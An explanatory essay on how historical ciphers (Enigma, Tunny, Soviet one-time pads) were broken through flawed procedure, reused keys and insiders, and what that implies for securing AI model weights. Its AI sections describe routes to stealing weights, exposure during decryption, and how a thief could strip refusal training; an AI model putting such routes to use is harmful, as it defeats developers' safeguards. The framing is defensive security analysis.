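# Why strong ciphers failed through human procedure, and what that implies for protecting AI model weights

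## What does it mean for a sound cipher to fail?

A cipher turns a readable message into an unreadable one, and back again, using a secret setting or number called a key. Some ciphers have so many possible keys that nobody can find the right one by brute force (trying them all), but codebreakers have still read messages in them. The most famous case is Enigma, the portable electrical machine that German forces used in the Second World War. Gordon Welchman, one of the British codebreakers, enjoyed reading Enigma messages that declared the machine secure. Thimbleby recounts in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses* (2016) that the Germans repeatedly reviewed its design and stayed confident in it while the British were decrypting its traffic in bulk.

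Strong ciphers often failed for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. Operators followed habits, used keys twice, or lost them to thieves and traitors. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now use encryption to help protect their model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. How much they can learn from the old failures depends on what went wrong in each case, because "the cipher failed" can describe several different events.

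### Keys, plaintext and ciphertext

The readable message is the plaintext and the scrambled one is the ciphertext. One simple cipher adds a key to the message letter by letter. Number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, write the key under the message, add each pair of numbers, and subtract 26 whenever the sum goes over 25. Here is the message SHIP with the key QXBM:

| Plaintext | S | H | I | P |
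|---|---|---|---|---|
| As numbers | 18 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Key | Q = 16 | X = 23 | B = 1 | M = 12 |
| Sum, minus 26 if over 25 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Ciphertext | I | E | J | B |

The recipient has the same key, subtracts it, and gets SHIP back. An eavesdropper who has only IEJB cannot find the message by trying every four-letter key, even though there are just 456,976 of them and a computer can try them all in a moment. The key QXBM turns IEJB into SHIP, the key PEWR turns it into TANK, and every other four-letter word also has a key that produces it. If the sender drew the key at random, the eavesdropper has no more reason to think the message is SHIP than before it arrived.

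A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the two parties keep secret and use only once. It makes the message unbreakable in theory, but it depends on people to meet those conditions. They must produce truly random letters, get them to both parties without a leak, and make sure no one uses the same page of the pad twice.

A large number of keys gives no such guarantee. A cipher that swaps each letter for a fixed substitute throughout the message has 26 × 25 × … × 1 possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, which is far too many to try by hand. Yet Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), solved a French message of this sort in a few lines. E is by far the most common letter in French, and the most common letter in the ciphertext was B, so B stood for E. The group BOB then had to be *été*, the only three-letter French word that begins and ends with an e. The single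 letter before it had to be *a*, the group JBJ had to be *ses*, and the rest of the sentence followed. Kerckhoffs wrote that one line of ciphertext is generally enough. The number of keys determines how much work it takes to try them all, but a codebreaker can use a different method that takes far less.

### Kerckhoffs's six conditions

Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, and he was writing for the French army, whose ciphers he thought poor. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can get by with many ingenious tricks, he observed. An army needs a system that serves all its commanders for years, and they cannot change their arrangements whenever they like or carry papers that would help an enemy who captured them. For that purpose he set six conditions:

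1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands.
3. The correspondents must be able to share and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use in the circumstances of war, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

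The second condition, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that security must rest on the key alone, not on keeping the tables, codebooks and machines secret. Kerckhoffs argued that when many people hold a secret device, the enemy can capture a copy in any skirmish, even if every clerk is honest. So he wanted a method that the army could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

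Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought the first condition too strict. They argued that wartime orders go stale within three or four hours, so a cipher need only hold that long, and frequent key changes would cover its weakness. Kerckhoffs replied that some secrets last longer than a day, such as what the commander of a besieged town tells the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has worked out a key, they can immediately read every further message that uses it. Enigma later bore out the second point. Its keys were valid for 24 hours, and *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* (Welchman, 1986) describes how one recovered daily key would open every message that used it, at a time when the British were intercepting hundreds of messages a day. Nor does a rule requiring key changes ensure that people make them. Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys at will essential, but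 also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through a long campaign.

In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a modern reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe judge that the first three of Kerckhoffs's conditions have lasted best and that digital systems have made the last three largely irrelevant. That is plainly true of the telegraph condition but much less convincing for ease of use. Computers now do the arithmetic, but people still decide who holds a key, where copies of it go and when to replace it, and they do so when tired or in a hurry. Thimbleby treats the sixth condition, ease of use, as an early statement of what engineers now study as human factors, the predictable ways in which fatigue and divided attention cause mistakes. Kerckhoffs himself did not think a good method was enough. He wrote that only officers who had learned codebreaking would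 avoid "the numerous blunders that endanger the key of the best ciphers" (as quoted in English by Gantmann and Akhawe).

The one-time pad meets the second condition completely, because its method is a line of arithmetic that anyone may know. It fails the third, because nobody can memorise a random key as long as all the messages they will ever send, so its stronger mathematics puts a heavier burden on the people who handle the key.

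### Three ways to fail

A cipher is sound if no known attack breaks it in practice when people use it exactly as intended. When an enemy reads the traffic, one of three things has happened, and each needs a different repair.

A cipher can fail because its mathematics is broken, in which case the attack works even on messages that the operators encrypted correctly. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded telegram that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish War, when the official who held the key was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try decoding it without the key, and the officer had the text within a few hours. The ministry needed a better cipher, because no amount of discipline would have made that one secure.

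The procedure may reveal the key or the message. Procedure means the rules and habits by which people choose, share, change and use keys. At the extreme, people stop encrypting altogether. Kerckhoffs cites a military historian's account of 1814, when the use of ciphers had lapsed and Napoleon's staff sent orders recalling his distant garrisons in plain French. The enemy seized most of the orders. Bad habits can also expose messages that are encrypted. In May 1940, the Germans kept the same Enigma machine but dropped a rule that had made operators encrypt each message's starting position twice, and the method that the British were then using stopped working. By Welchman's account, carelessness among German operators kept the codebreakers going until the first British codebreaking machines arrived months later.

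An insider may also hand over the key. Insiders are people with legitimate access, including contractors and partners' staff, who misuse it or are careless with it. A stronger cipher doesn't prevent this, nor does it help if outside spies or thieves get the key. Kerckhoffs notes that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake the towns of Mequinenza and Lérida. Welchman thought that the Polish and British breaks of Enigma might not have happened without a coup by Gustave Bertrand, a French captain involved in espionage.

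Enigma therefore falls under two of these headings, and partly under the third, because its design was also flawed. On each machine, the key and the lamp for a letter shared a wire. Pressing a key disconnected its own lamp, so no letter could encrypt as itself. The shared wire also meant that if A lit the lamp for B, then B had to light the lamp for A. A machine without these two constraints could scramble the alphabet in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways at any one moment. Enigma could only sort the 26 letters into 13 pairs. Thimbleby calculates that there are about 8 × 10¹² ways to do this (25 × 23 × 21 × … × 1), because the first letter has 25 possible partners, the next unpaired letter has 23, and so on. He shows that parts available at the time, such as rotors with twice as many contacts, could have removed both flaws.

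Thimbleby concludes that design deserves at least as much attention as operators do, since a design fault weakens every message however disciplined the operator is. This is a serious objection to blaming careless clerks alone. But codebreakers needed more than these flaws to read the traffic. The flaws made it easier to exploit other things, including guesses at a message's wording, which the British learned to make by studying traffic that careless operators had already let them read. The rule about encrypting the starting position twice was an official instruction, so operators who obeyed it were using Enigma exactly as intended, and the Poles broke the cipher because of it. By a strict reading of the definition, then, Enigma was not sound before May 1940, though it came closer afterward. Soundness is a matter of degree, and it depends on a cipher's instructions as well as the cipher itself.

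### The weights of an AI model

A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. OpenAI describes them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Anyone with the weights, suitable chips and knowledge of how the model is laid out can run it.

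Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. A study of weight security by RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be worked out from them. Leaked weights cannot be recalled, and RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, involving a model that ranked among the most capable of its time.

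Theft of a model's weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but these safeguards run outside the weights and a thief has no reason to install them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and although the effects of that training are stored in the weights, anyone who holds the weights can weaken them with further training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found that the measures that protect closed models do not reliably work once weights are widely available. Its finding concerns models whose weights anyone can download, but a thief with a private copy can run and modify the model just as freely.

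Developers can encrypt the file that holds a model's weights, and a modern cipher will make a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. But to answer a question, the chips multiply the user's input by the weights, which in ordinary operation must first be decrypted. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, identify this decryption as the gap that conventional defences leave open. Some of them work for firms that sell AI security services, but the claim does not rest on their judgement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same exposure: while a model runs, its weights are unencrypted in the host computer's memory and on the links between chips, where the operating system, or a person with physical access to the machine, can read them.

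Model weights are also exposed for a long time. A message needs decrypting once, by its recipient, but a model in service may run on rented chips and in shared data centres, and *CloakLM* (2026) notes that a model's weights stay unchanged across millions of requests. Confidential computing uses special hardware that can keep the weights encrypted for more of that time, but someone must still decide which machines and which software may receive the key. Gekker and colleagues name the complexity of managing keys at scale as one barrier that may keep companies from using confidential computing.

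The same three kinds of failure therefore apply to model weights. RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get at weights. Some exploit flaws in encryption or authentication. Others exploit failures of procedure, such as misconfigured systems, forgotten copies with weaker protection, and passwords left where others can find them. The list also includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. It does not show how often each route succeeds, and a company needs very different defences against a capable state than against amateurs, which is why RAND grades defences in five security levels. But an attacker who can take the weights from a running machine, or persuade an employee to copy them, does not need to break the cipher.

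Developers can keep weights, which are a single large object, on a limited set of guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research know-how, which is scattered across documents, conversations and people's heads. Selling access to the model weakens this advantage, because every new site that serves it needs the weights and a key to unlock them.

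## How did operators' habits help to break Enigma?

German forces had to give every station that would read their messages an Enigma key, and they let each operator choose part of the key for each message. Codebreakers broke Enigma partly by guessing what tired or hurried operators would choose. But official rules made those guesses more useful, and in one important case the rules alone were enough to break it.

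### The machine and its settings

An Enigma machine had a keyboard, three rotors and a panel of 26 lamps. Each rotor was a disc with 26 electrical contacts on each face and internal wires connecting the two faces in an irregular pattern. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through the rotors from right to left, turned back at a fixed reflector, and returned through the rotors by another path to light a lamp. The operator read the letter on that lamp. Each key press also moved the right-hand rotor on by one place, so pressing the same key again would usually light a different lamp. The other rotors moved much less often.

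The military version added a plugboard, where each cable swapped two letters on the way into the rotors and again on the way out. Each rotor also carried a ring marked with the alphabet, which could turn relative to the wiring inside. The operator saw one letter of each ring through a small window. An enemy who learned that the windows showed FEN would therefore still need the ring settings to work out the wiring's position.

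Every operator on a network had the same daily key, which specified the rotor order, the ring settings and the plugboard cables. By the time the British were reading Enigma, the key specified three rotors from a set of five, and ten cables.

| Choice | Calculation | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rotors and their order | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |
| Rotor positions | 26 × 26 × 26 | 17,576 |
| Plugboard wirings | 26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
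| All together | 60 × 17,576 × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

The plugboard figure starts from the 26! ways to order the alphabet, then divides out the differences that have no effect: the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the ten pairs, and the order of the letters within each pair. A machine testing a million settings a second would need about five million years to try all 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. Google Arts & Culture's *Bletchley Park and its connections to today's cyber security* gives a larger total of 103 sextillion (about 10²³), apparently because it includes ring settings.

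### The order to encrypt the message key twice

If every message on a given day had started from the same rotor position, the first letters of all the messages would have shared one substitution alphabet, the second letters another, and so on. Codebreakers with enough messages can solve such alphabets easily. The Germans knew this, so they had each operator choose a new three-letter starting position, called the message key, for each message. The operator then had to tell the recipient the key.

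Until September 1938 the daily key included a basic position for enciphering message keys. The operator turned the rotors to this position, typed the message key twice, and sent the six letters that lit up. Then he turned the rotors to the message key and typed the message. The repetition guarded against poor radio reception, as Marian Rejewski explains in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*. Rejewski was one of three young mathematicians at the Polish Cipher Bureau, and he began studying Enigma in the autumn of 1932.

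He saw that the first and fourth letters of every message concealed the same letter. Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three sample openings: DMQ VBN, VON PUY and PUC FMQ. In the first, some unknown letter became D in first place and V in fourth place, so D leads to V. In the same way, the second opening leads from V to P and the third from P to F, which makes a chain, D-V-P-F. With 60 to 80 messages from one day, the chains closed into loops that covered the whole alphabet. For one day the loops were:

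(DVPFKXGZYO) (EIJMUNQLHT) (BC) (RW) (A) (S)

Loops of the same length always came in pairs, because Enigma swapped letters two at a time. Rejewski proved that any two letters the machine swapped in the first position lay in different loops of the same length. In this example, A and S are the only loops of one letter, so the machine must have swapped them in that position. Any message key that began with A would therefore begin with S once enciphered.

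Rejewski then guessed that some operators would choose AAA as their message key. Three of that day's encrypted keys began with S: SUG SMF, SJM SPO and SYX SCW. The loops for the second and fifth letters put A in a loop of three letters, so its partner had to be in the other loop of three, which contained C, G and Y. U and J were not in that loop, so only SYX SCW could stand for AAA. When Rejewski assumed that it did, many of the other keys turned into BBB, CCC and similar triples. He had recovered the day's message keys without knowing the daily key or how the rotors were wired. When the Germans banned triple letters, operators started to avoid using any letter even twice, and he could exploit that habit just as well.

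Rejewski needed more than good guesses about operators to work out the wiring. His equations had too many unknowns until French intelligence supplied two months of daily keys. According to *The Polish Codebreakers*, the keys came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher office who sold secrets. Rejewski called the French documents the decisive factor in uncovering the machine's secrets. He also had to guess the order in which the keyboard's wires reached the rotors. He lost weeks assuming that the military Enigma used the order of the keyboard, as the commercial one did, but its designers had used alphabetical order. Dillwyn Knox, who led the British work on Enigma, had not guessed this and asked about it first when the Poles shared their results in July 1939.

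By early 1938 the Poles were reading about three-quarters of the Enigma messages they intercepted. On 15 September 1938 most German units stopped using a shared basic position. Operators chose a new one for every message and sent it unencrypted, but still encrypted the message key twice. Rejewski's loop method stopped working because it needed many messages with the same basic position.

His colleague Henryk Zygalski found another use for the repetition. Sometimes the same letter appeared in first and fourth place, as in PST PWA. This can happen at about 40% of rotor settings, according to Casselman's *The Polish Attack on Enigma II*. The plugboard did not affect whether a repeat was possible, so the codebreakers could ignore its wiring. Zygalski made a sheet for each position of the left-hand rotor, with a grid for the positions of the other two, and punched a hole wherever a repeat was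 possible. The codebreakers collected a day's repeats, stacked the matching sheets, and shifted each one according to the basic position that the operator had sent unencrypted. Light came through only where every repeat was possible. Each repeat ruled out about 60% of the remaining settings, so a dozen would reduce the 105,456 possible rotor settings to one or two.

Zygalski's sheets worked because the rule itself revealed the key. They did not depend on any bad habit, since operators who chose their message keys at random would also produce repeats.

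In December 1938 the Germans added two rotors to the original three, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles had finished two sets of sheets and now needed 58 more. They could work out the new rotors' wiring because the SD, the Nazi party's security service, adopted the new rotors but kept the old shared basic position until July 1939, which let the Poles use their earlier methods on its messages. The British later produced all 60 sets and used them from January 1940 until the Germans dropped the repetition. A mailing-list post, *the Herival tip*, dates that change to 1 May 1940. Welchman, writing decades later, remembered it as happening soon after Germany invaded France on 10 May.

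### Lazy starts and predictable keys

At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, a section called Hut 6 worked on German army and air force Enigma. In an account printed in NOVA's *Mind of a Codebreaker*, John Herivel, then a new recruit there, describes imagining a lazy, rushed or frightened operator setting up his machine first thing in the morning. After putting in the rotors, setting the rings and shutting the lid, the operator was supposed to turn the rotors to a random basic position. If he used whatever letters were already showing instead, they would be close to the day's ring setting, and he would send them unencrypted.

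One such operator would be impossible to spot, but several on the same network would choose basic positions close to one another. Herivel thought that a cluster could narrow the 17,576 possible ring settings to 20 or 30. Hut 6 checked each day's first messages for clusters from February 1940 but found nothing useful until the invasion in May, when operators under pressure began to do what Herivel had predicted. According to *the Herival tip*, on 22 May Hut 6 read its first message since the rule change.

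Hut 6 combined the Herivel tip with "cillies", or predictable message keys, to find the rotor order and plugboard settings, which the tip alone did not reveal. The name may have come from one operator's habit of using the letters CIL. Operators also chose girlfriends' names, obscenities and runs of adjacent letters on the keyboard. Codes and Ciphers' *The vulnerabilities of the Enigma machine and how these were exploited* gives the example of BER followed by LIN. The operator sent BER unencrypted as the basic position, so codebreakers could guess that the encrypted message key was LIN. If they were right, they knew what three encrypted letters stood for, and with the ring setting they could begin to test rotor orders and work out plugboard pairs.

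Another security rule made cillies more common. The Germans limited messages to 250 letters so that no message would use too long a stretch of the machine's cycle. Operators had to split longer messages into parts and choose a new basic position and message key for each. Many used the position where the rotors had stopped at the end of the previous part. An eavesdropper could then count back by the length of that part to estimate its message key, the position where the rotors had started.

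Cillies continued long after 1940. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's internal history, describes one SS station that was still using AAA in 1942. On 30 December that year, an operator encrypted a five-part message with the keys PRO, SIT, NEU, JAH and RXY, which together spell the New Year greeting *Prosit Neujahr*, followed by XY.

### Guessing the text

A crib is a piece of plaintext that a codebreaker guesses is in a message. Cribs were easy to find in German messages because many began with standard addresses and ended with the sender's rank and name. In the early years a common opening was ANX, from *an*, meaning "to", followed by an X for a space. The most famous crib on one SS network came from weather reports that ended with the times of sunrise and sunset at Kraków. The codebreakers looked up the times in the *Nautical Almanac* and could usually predict about 50 letters.

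Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers work out where a crib belonged. Suppose the ciphertext is TKQARWUKZ and the crib is KRAKAU, the German name for Kraków. The crib cannot start at the second letter, because K would then stand for K, or at the fourth, because R would stand for R. A wrong placement of a 50-letter crib has about a 14% chance of producing no such clash.

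Mavis Lever, a codebreaker who worked with Knox, once noticed that a message contained no L. In 200 letters of random text, at least one letter would be missing only about once in a hundred messages. She realised that the sender, told to transmit a dummy message, had pressed L over and over. The whole text was therefore a crib, and by her account it revealed the wiring of a new rotor. Thimbleby points out that the official Enigma manual encouraged something similar. An operator who made a mistake near the end of a message had to return the rotors to their starting point, and the manual suggested then pressing any key once for each correct letter to get back to the right place.

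Hut 6 used the bombe, a machine that Alan Turing designed, to turn a crib into a daily key. For example, a crib might imply that A becomes T at the third letter of a message, T becomes N at the seventh, and N becomes A at the twelfth. The bombe could then test the assumption that the plugboard connects A to G. For any rotor setting, following G through the rotors at the third position gives the letter connected to T. Following that letter through at the seventh gives N's partner, and following N's partner through at the twelfth gives A's partner, which should be G. If it is another letter, the assumption is wrong, and if all 26 assumptions about A fail, the rotor setting is wrong. The bombe ran these tests electrically, and the method let it search about a million combinations of rotor order and position without searching the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ plugboard wirings. Welchman added the "diagonal board",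 which used the fact that a cable connecting A to G also connects G to A. This gave the bombe more deductions to check and made it much more powerful.

### Rules and habits of the people who made the keys

The officials who drew up the daily keys were also predictable. They never put a rotor in the same slot two days running, according to Codes and Ciphers' *The first breaks into Enigma in Bletchley Park*. Anyone who knew one day's rotor order could therefore rule out many orders for the next, though the officials may have thought the practice made the keys more varied.

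Suppose yesterday's rotor order was I, II, III. Of the 60 possible orders, 21 keep exactly one rotor in the same slot, 6 keep two and 1 keeps all three. Ruling out those 28 leaves 32, so the bombes had just over half as much work to do. The navy's rules ruled out a larger share. It used eight rotors, which gives 336 orders, but Sale reports in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that its rules could cut the number worth testing to as few as 10 or 20.

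The SS also reused part of its Enigma key in a much weaker code. In 1942 concentration camps radioed daily prisoner numbers to Berlin in a code that replaced digits with letters. *The History of Hut 6* records that the ten letters came from the first five plugboard pairs in that day's key for an Enigma network the British called Orange. Breaking the easy code each morning gave Hut 6 half of the plugboard. From May 1942 to January 1943 it broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month. The camps then stopped sending these messages by radio, and over the next seven months the average fell to 7, although other clues were also becoming scarcer. The air force had made a similar mistake. By Welchman's account, its code for sending weather reports to aircraft used letter swaps taken from the day's Enigma plugboard.

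### Was Enigma unbreakable if used properly?

Codes and Ciphers states of Enigma, "If used properly it was unbreakable". Lever likewise said that her team could not have solved the messages if the Germans had kept to the rule book. She was right about the messages she worked on, which her team usually solved because somebody had made a mistake. But until May 1940 the rule book itself required the repetition that Zygalski's sheets exploited. The ban on putting a rotor in the same slot two days running was also a rule, and officials followed it faithfully.

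After May 1940 the claim is more plausible. Codes and Ciphers notes that the only really successful attacks without a crib were the Polish ones, which needed the repeated message key. The Security Police key, which Hut 6 called T.G.D., shows what careful use could achieve. Hut 6 never broke T.G.D. during the war, though it had heard that the Poles had read it as early as 1937, when operators still repeated the message key. As far as Hut 6 knew, T.G.D.'s operators never produced a cilly, and no one found a convincing case of a T.G.D. message that also appeared in another key. The few decoded messages that Hut 6 could examine, from July 1939, were mostly in code before they were enciphered on Enigma, which would have left little text to guess.

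Most networks could not easily copy this. Quince, another SS network, produced fewer cillies during 1943, but Hut 6 still broke it almost daily until the end of the war using standard addresses and signatures. An army needs to identify the sender and recipient of its reports. With random keys and no predictable text, Enigma may well have been unbreakable with the methods of the time, but few organisations of that size could have used it that way for years.

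### Were the designers more at fault than the operators?

Thimbleby thinks the designers deserve most of the blame. He argues that operators work in harsh conditions where some mistakes are certain, while designers can take their time, run tests and fix a fault for everyone at once. A better machine could have prevented some bad habits. If Enigma had spun its rotors to a random position by itself, there would have been no Herivel tip, and a key on the keyboard that produced random letters would have made dummy messages safe.

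Some codebreakers defended the design. Herivel believed that Enigma would have been useless if it had not swapped letters in pairs, because the swapping let operators encrypt and decrypt with the same settings. Thimbleby replies that a simple switch between encrypting and decrypting would have been just as convenient. He adds that some pre-war Enigma models did not have this weakness, and that the British Typex and American SIGABA machines had different designs. The Germans kept improving Enigma by adding rotors and accessories, but they did not fix the faulty wiring. One accessory, a dial called the Uhr that varied the plugboard connections, gave operators so much trouble that they made the serious mistake of sending some messages both with and without it.

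Welchman claimed that the Germans could have all but stopped the codebreaking by issuing single-ended plugboard cables, so that connecting A to X no longer connected X to A. Thimbleby is right that the machine as a whole would still have swapped letters in pairs, but his objection looks mistaken because the diagonal board relied on the pairing in the plugboard itself, which those cables would have removed. If Welchman was right, the fix was even cheaper than Thimbleby's redesigned circuits, which makes the Germans' failure to find it harder to excuse.

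Thimbleby concedes that no one can know whether his circuits would have helped during the war, that one of them used diodes that might have been too unreliable in the field, and that the study of human factors did not yet exist. He also lists predictable text, reused keys and bad rules for choosing settings among the other causes of Enigma's failure.

The repeated message key is a good test of Thimbleby's argument. If the Germans had fixed both wiring flaws but kept the repetition, the first and fourth letters would still have concealed the same letter, so a version of Zygalski's sheets would still have worked. Repeats would have been possible at about 63% of settings instead of 40%, since that is the chance that a random shuffle of the alphabet leaves at least one letter in place. Codebreakers would have needed about 30 repeats, instead of about 15, to search all 60 rotor orders. Dropping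 the repetition required no new equipment and made the sheets useless at once. Most of the blame for the period before May 1940 therefore belongs to the officials who wrote the procedure, rather than to the machine's designers or operators. Thimbleby's argument is stronger for the years of the bombe, when Hut 6 still needed predictable messages but the wiring made each crib easier to place and the pairing of letters helped the bombe to exploit it.

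## What happens when a key is used twice?

If someone encrypts two messages with the same page of a one-time pad, an eavesdropper who has both can cancel the key by subtracting one from the other, however random the key was. The British used this kind of mistake to work out the design of a German cipher machine years before they saw one, and the Americans used it to read telegrams from Soviet spies. Programmers have since repeated the mistake in several forms.

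### How the key cancels

Call the two plaintexts P₁ and P₂, the key K, and the ciphertexts C₁ and C₂. The letter-by-letter addition that turned SHIP into IEJB gives:

C₁ = P₁ + K

C₂ = P₂ + K

C₁ − C₂ = (P₁ + K) − (P₂ + K) = P₁ − P₂

In this example, the sender has added the same twelve random letters to two different messages. Codebreakers call such a pair a depth of two. The last row subtracts the second ciphertext from the first, adding 26 whenever the result is negative. This cancels the key and leaves the eavesdropper with the difference between two messages in ordinary language.

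| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ciphertext | L | J | R | L | P | X | E | H | B | O | A | N |
| Second ciphertext | B | Z | R | T | N | N | D | L | Y | X | A | V |
| Difference | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 22 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 18 |

Suppose a codebreaker guesses that the first message begins with ATTACK. Subtracting the differences from those six letters gives the start of the second message as QJTIAA, so the guess is wrong. CONVOY gives SENDMO, which looks like the start of SEND MORE. Adding the next two differences to R and E gives S and A, so the first message continues CONVOY SA. If the word is SAILED, the second message ends in FUEL. The codebreaker has now read both messages, CONVOY SAILED and SEND MORE FUEL, and can subtract either one from its ciphertext to get the key.

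The first ciphertext alone could not have ruled out ATTACK, just as IEJB could not rule out TANK. The second ciphertext provides a test, because the key that turns the first into ATTACK turns the second into nonsense.

A difference of zero means that both messages have the same letter in that position. If the sender encrypts the same message twice with the same key, every difference is zero, and the eavesdropper learns only that the messages match. Some attacks on encrypted computer memory exploit even this kind of repetition. A sender who repeats a message with small changes gives away far more.

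### The message of 30 August 1941

In 1941 the German army began sending messages between its highest commands by radio teleprinter, encrypted with the Lorenz SZ40, a machine Bletchley Park called Tunny. A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off signals. Tunny produced a long stream of key characters and added them to the message signal by signal: two matching signals made "off", and two different ones made "on". Tiltman's *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* gives the example of the letter P, which is off-on-on-off-on. Adding the key letter O, off-off-off-on-on, makes off-on-on-on-off, which is C. Adding O again turns C back into P, so the sender and recipient could use identical machines with identical settings.

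Twelve wheels generated the key. Each had between 23 and 61 positions, so there were about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ possible starting points. At first, the operator began each transmission with an indicator, twelve unencrypted letters that gave the starting position of each wheel. John Tiltman, a senior codebreaker at Bletchley Park, could tell that operators were choosing these letters themselves because some indicators were words, such as GRAFZEPPELIN. Another indicator, KAEFERBOECKS, appeared four times and was perhaps a colleague's rude nickname.

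Anyone listening could also see when two messages had the same indicator, and therefore the same key. On 30 August 1941 the British intercepted two such messages, which Tiltman says went from Vienna to Athens. Both began with the indicator HQIBPEXEZMUG. One was 3,976 characters long and the other about 500 characters longer.

The two texts were attempts at the same message, but the operator typed it differently the second time. Stanford University's *Depth Attack* (2008) describes how the codebreakers tried the common opening SPRUCHNUMMER, "message number", in one text and got the abbreviation SPRUCHNR in the other. From then on the texts were out of step. The operator also used different spacing and made typing mistakes, which he then corrected. Once Tiltman realised that the texts were nearly the same, he could use the words he read in one to predict what came a little later in the other.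 In about ten days he had read both to the end of the shorter one.

Tiltman still had to decide which text belonged to which ciphertext. Adding and subtracting are the same operation on Tunny, so swapping the two messages doesn't change the difference between the ciphertexts, and each stretch of text gives two possible keys. According to the wartime report that Codes and Ciphers reproduces, the codebreakers had read only scattered fragments of earlier depths and had to make this choice for each one. This time the text was continuous, so he had to choose only once. The message that ended first had to belong to the shorter ciphertext, which gave him 3,976 characters of key.

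The Germans may have noticed the mistake. Codes and Ciphers records that Tunny traffic almost stopped for a few days and that no more true depths appeared that year. But the British already had the key and could study it for as long as they liked.

### From the key to the machine

For about three months nobody could find a pattern in the key. Then W. T. Tutte, a new member of the Research Section, received a copy. Tutte recalls in *FISH and I* that he took the first of the five signals from each character and wrote them in rows, hoping that anything repeating at a regular interval would line up in columns. Eleven of the twelve indicator letters seemed to have 25 possible values and the last only 23, so he tried both numbers at once with rows of 23 × 25 = 575 signals.

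Tutte found little in the columns, but he saw patterns repeating along the diagonals. In rows of 575, a pattern that recurs every 574 places moves one place to the left in each new row. He tried rows of 574, which worked better, and then rows of 41, a prime factor of 574, which worked better still. The stream was the sum of two others. One came from a wheel with 41 positions that moved at every character, and the other from a wheel with 43 positions that sometimes stood still.

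The rest of the section joined in and found similar pairs of wheels behind the other four signals, as well as two wheels that controlled when the irregular ones moved. They had worked out the structure of the whole machine. Tiltman says the British found two machines of a later model in a German field marshal's communications train just after the surrender in 1945.

Tutte thought that the Germans had made two serious errors and would have got away with either one alone. They had sent a long depth, and they had given the irregular wheels patterns with too many runs of the same signal, which left traces in the key. In early 1942 another depth gave the British about 1,000 characters of key, but the Germans had corrected the patterns by then, and Tutte's method failed. That supports his view, though the new key was also only a quarter as long as the first.

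Bletchley Park eventually learned to read Tunny without waiting for depths. The five irregular wheels always moved together or stood still together, and Tutte found that this left a slight statistical bias in the ciphertext. Colossus, an early electronic computer, did the counting needed to exploit it. So Tunny was not a sound cipher either, by the definition used for Enigma. But the codebreakers could look for that bias only because they knew how the wheels moved, which they had learned from a message that someone had sent twice.

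### Soviet pads with duplicate pages

The Soviet Union encrypted its most secret telegrams with one-time pads, and its clerks followed the rule of using each page only once. American codebreakers still read some of the telegrams, in a project later named Venona, because the manufacturer had printed some pages twice.

A Soviet clerk first replaced the words of a message with four-digit numbers from a codebook. The clerk then added digits from the pad, one at a time and without carrying, so that 4817 plus 6550 became 0367. The US Army had been collecting these telegrams since 1939 but made no serious attempt to read them until 1 February 1943, when Gene Grabeel began sorting them at Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking centre in Virginia.

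A 1995 internal history by the NSA, which later inherited the work, describes how the codebreakers found the duplicates. In October 1943, they used punched-card machines to compare the first and last five groups in 10,000 telegrams about trade. Two telegrams that begin with the same phrase and use the same page of key will also begin with the same digits. Ten thousand telegrams make about 50 million pairs, so some 500 pairs should agree on any one five-digit group by chance, but hardly any should agree on two groups in a row. The machines found seven long matches. Two codebreakers then found that many of the telegrams sent just before and after these also matched, so the duplicate pages evidently came in runs.

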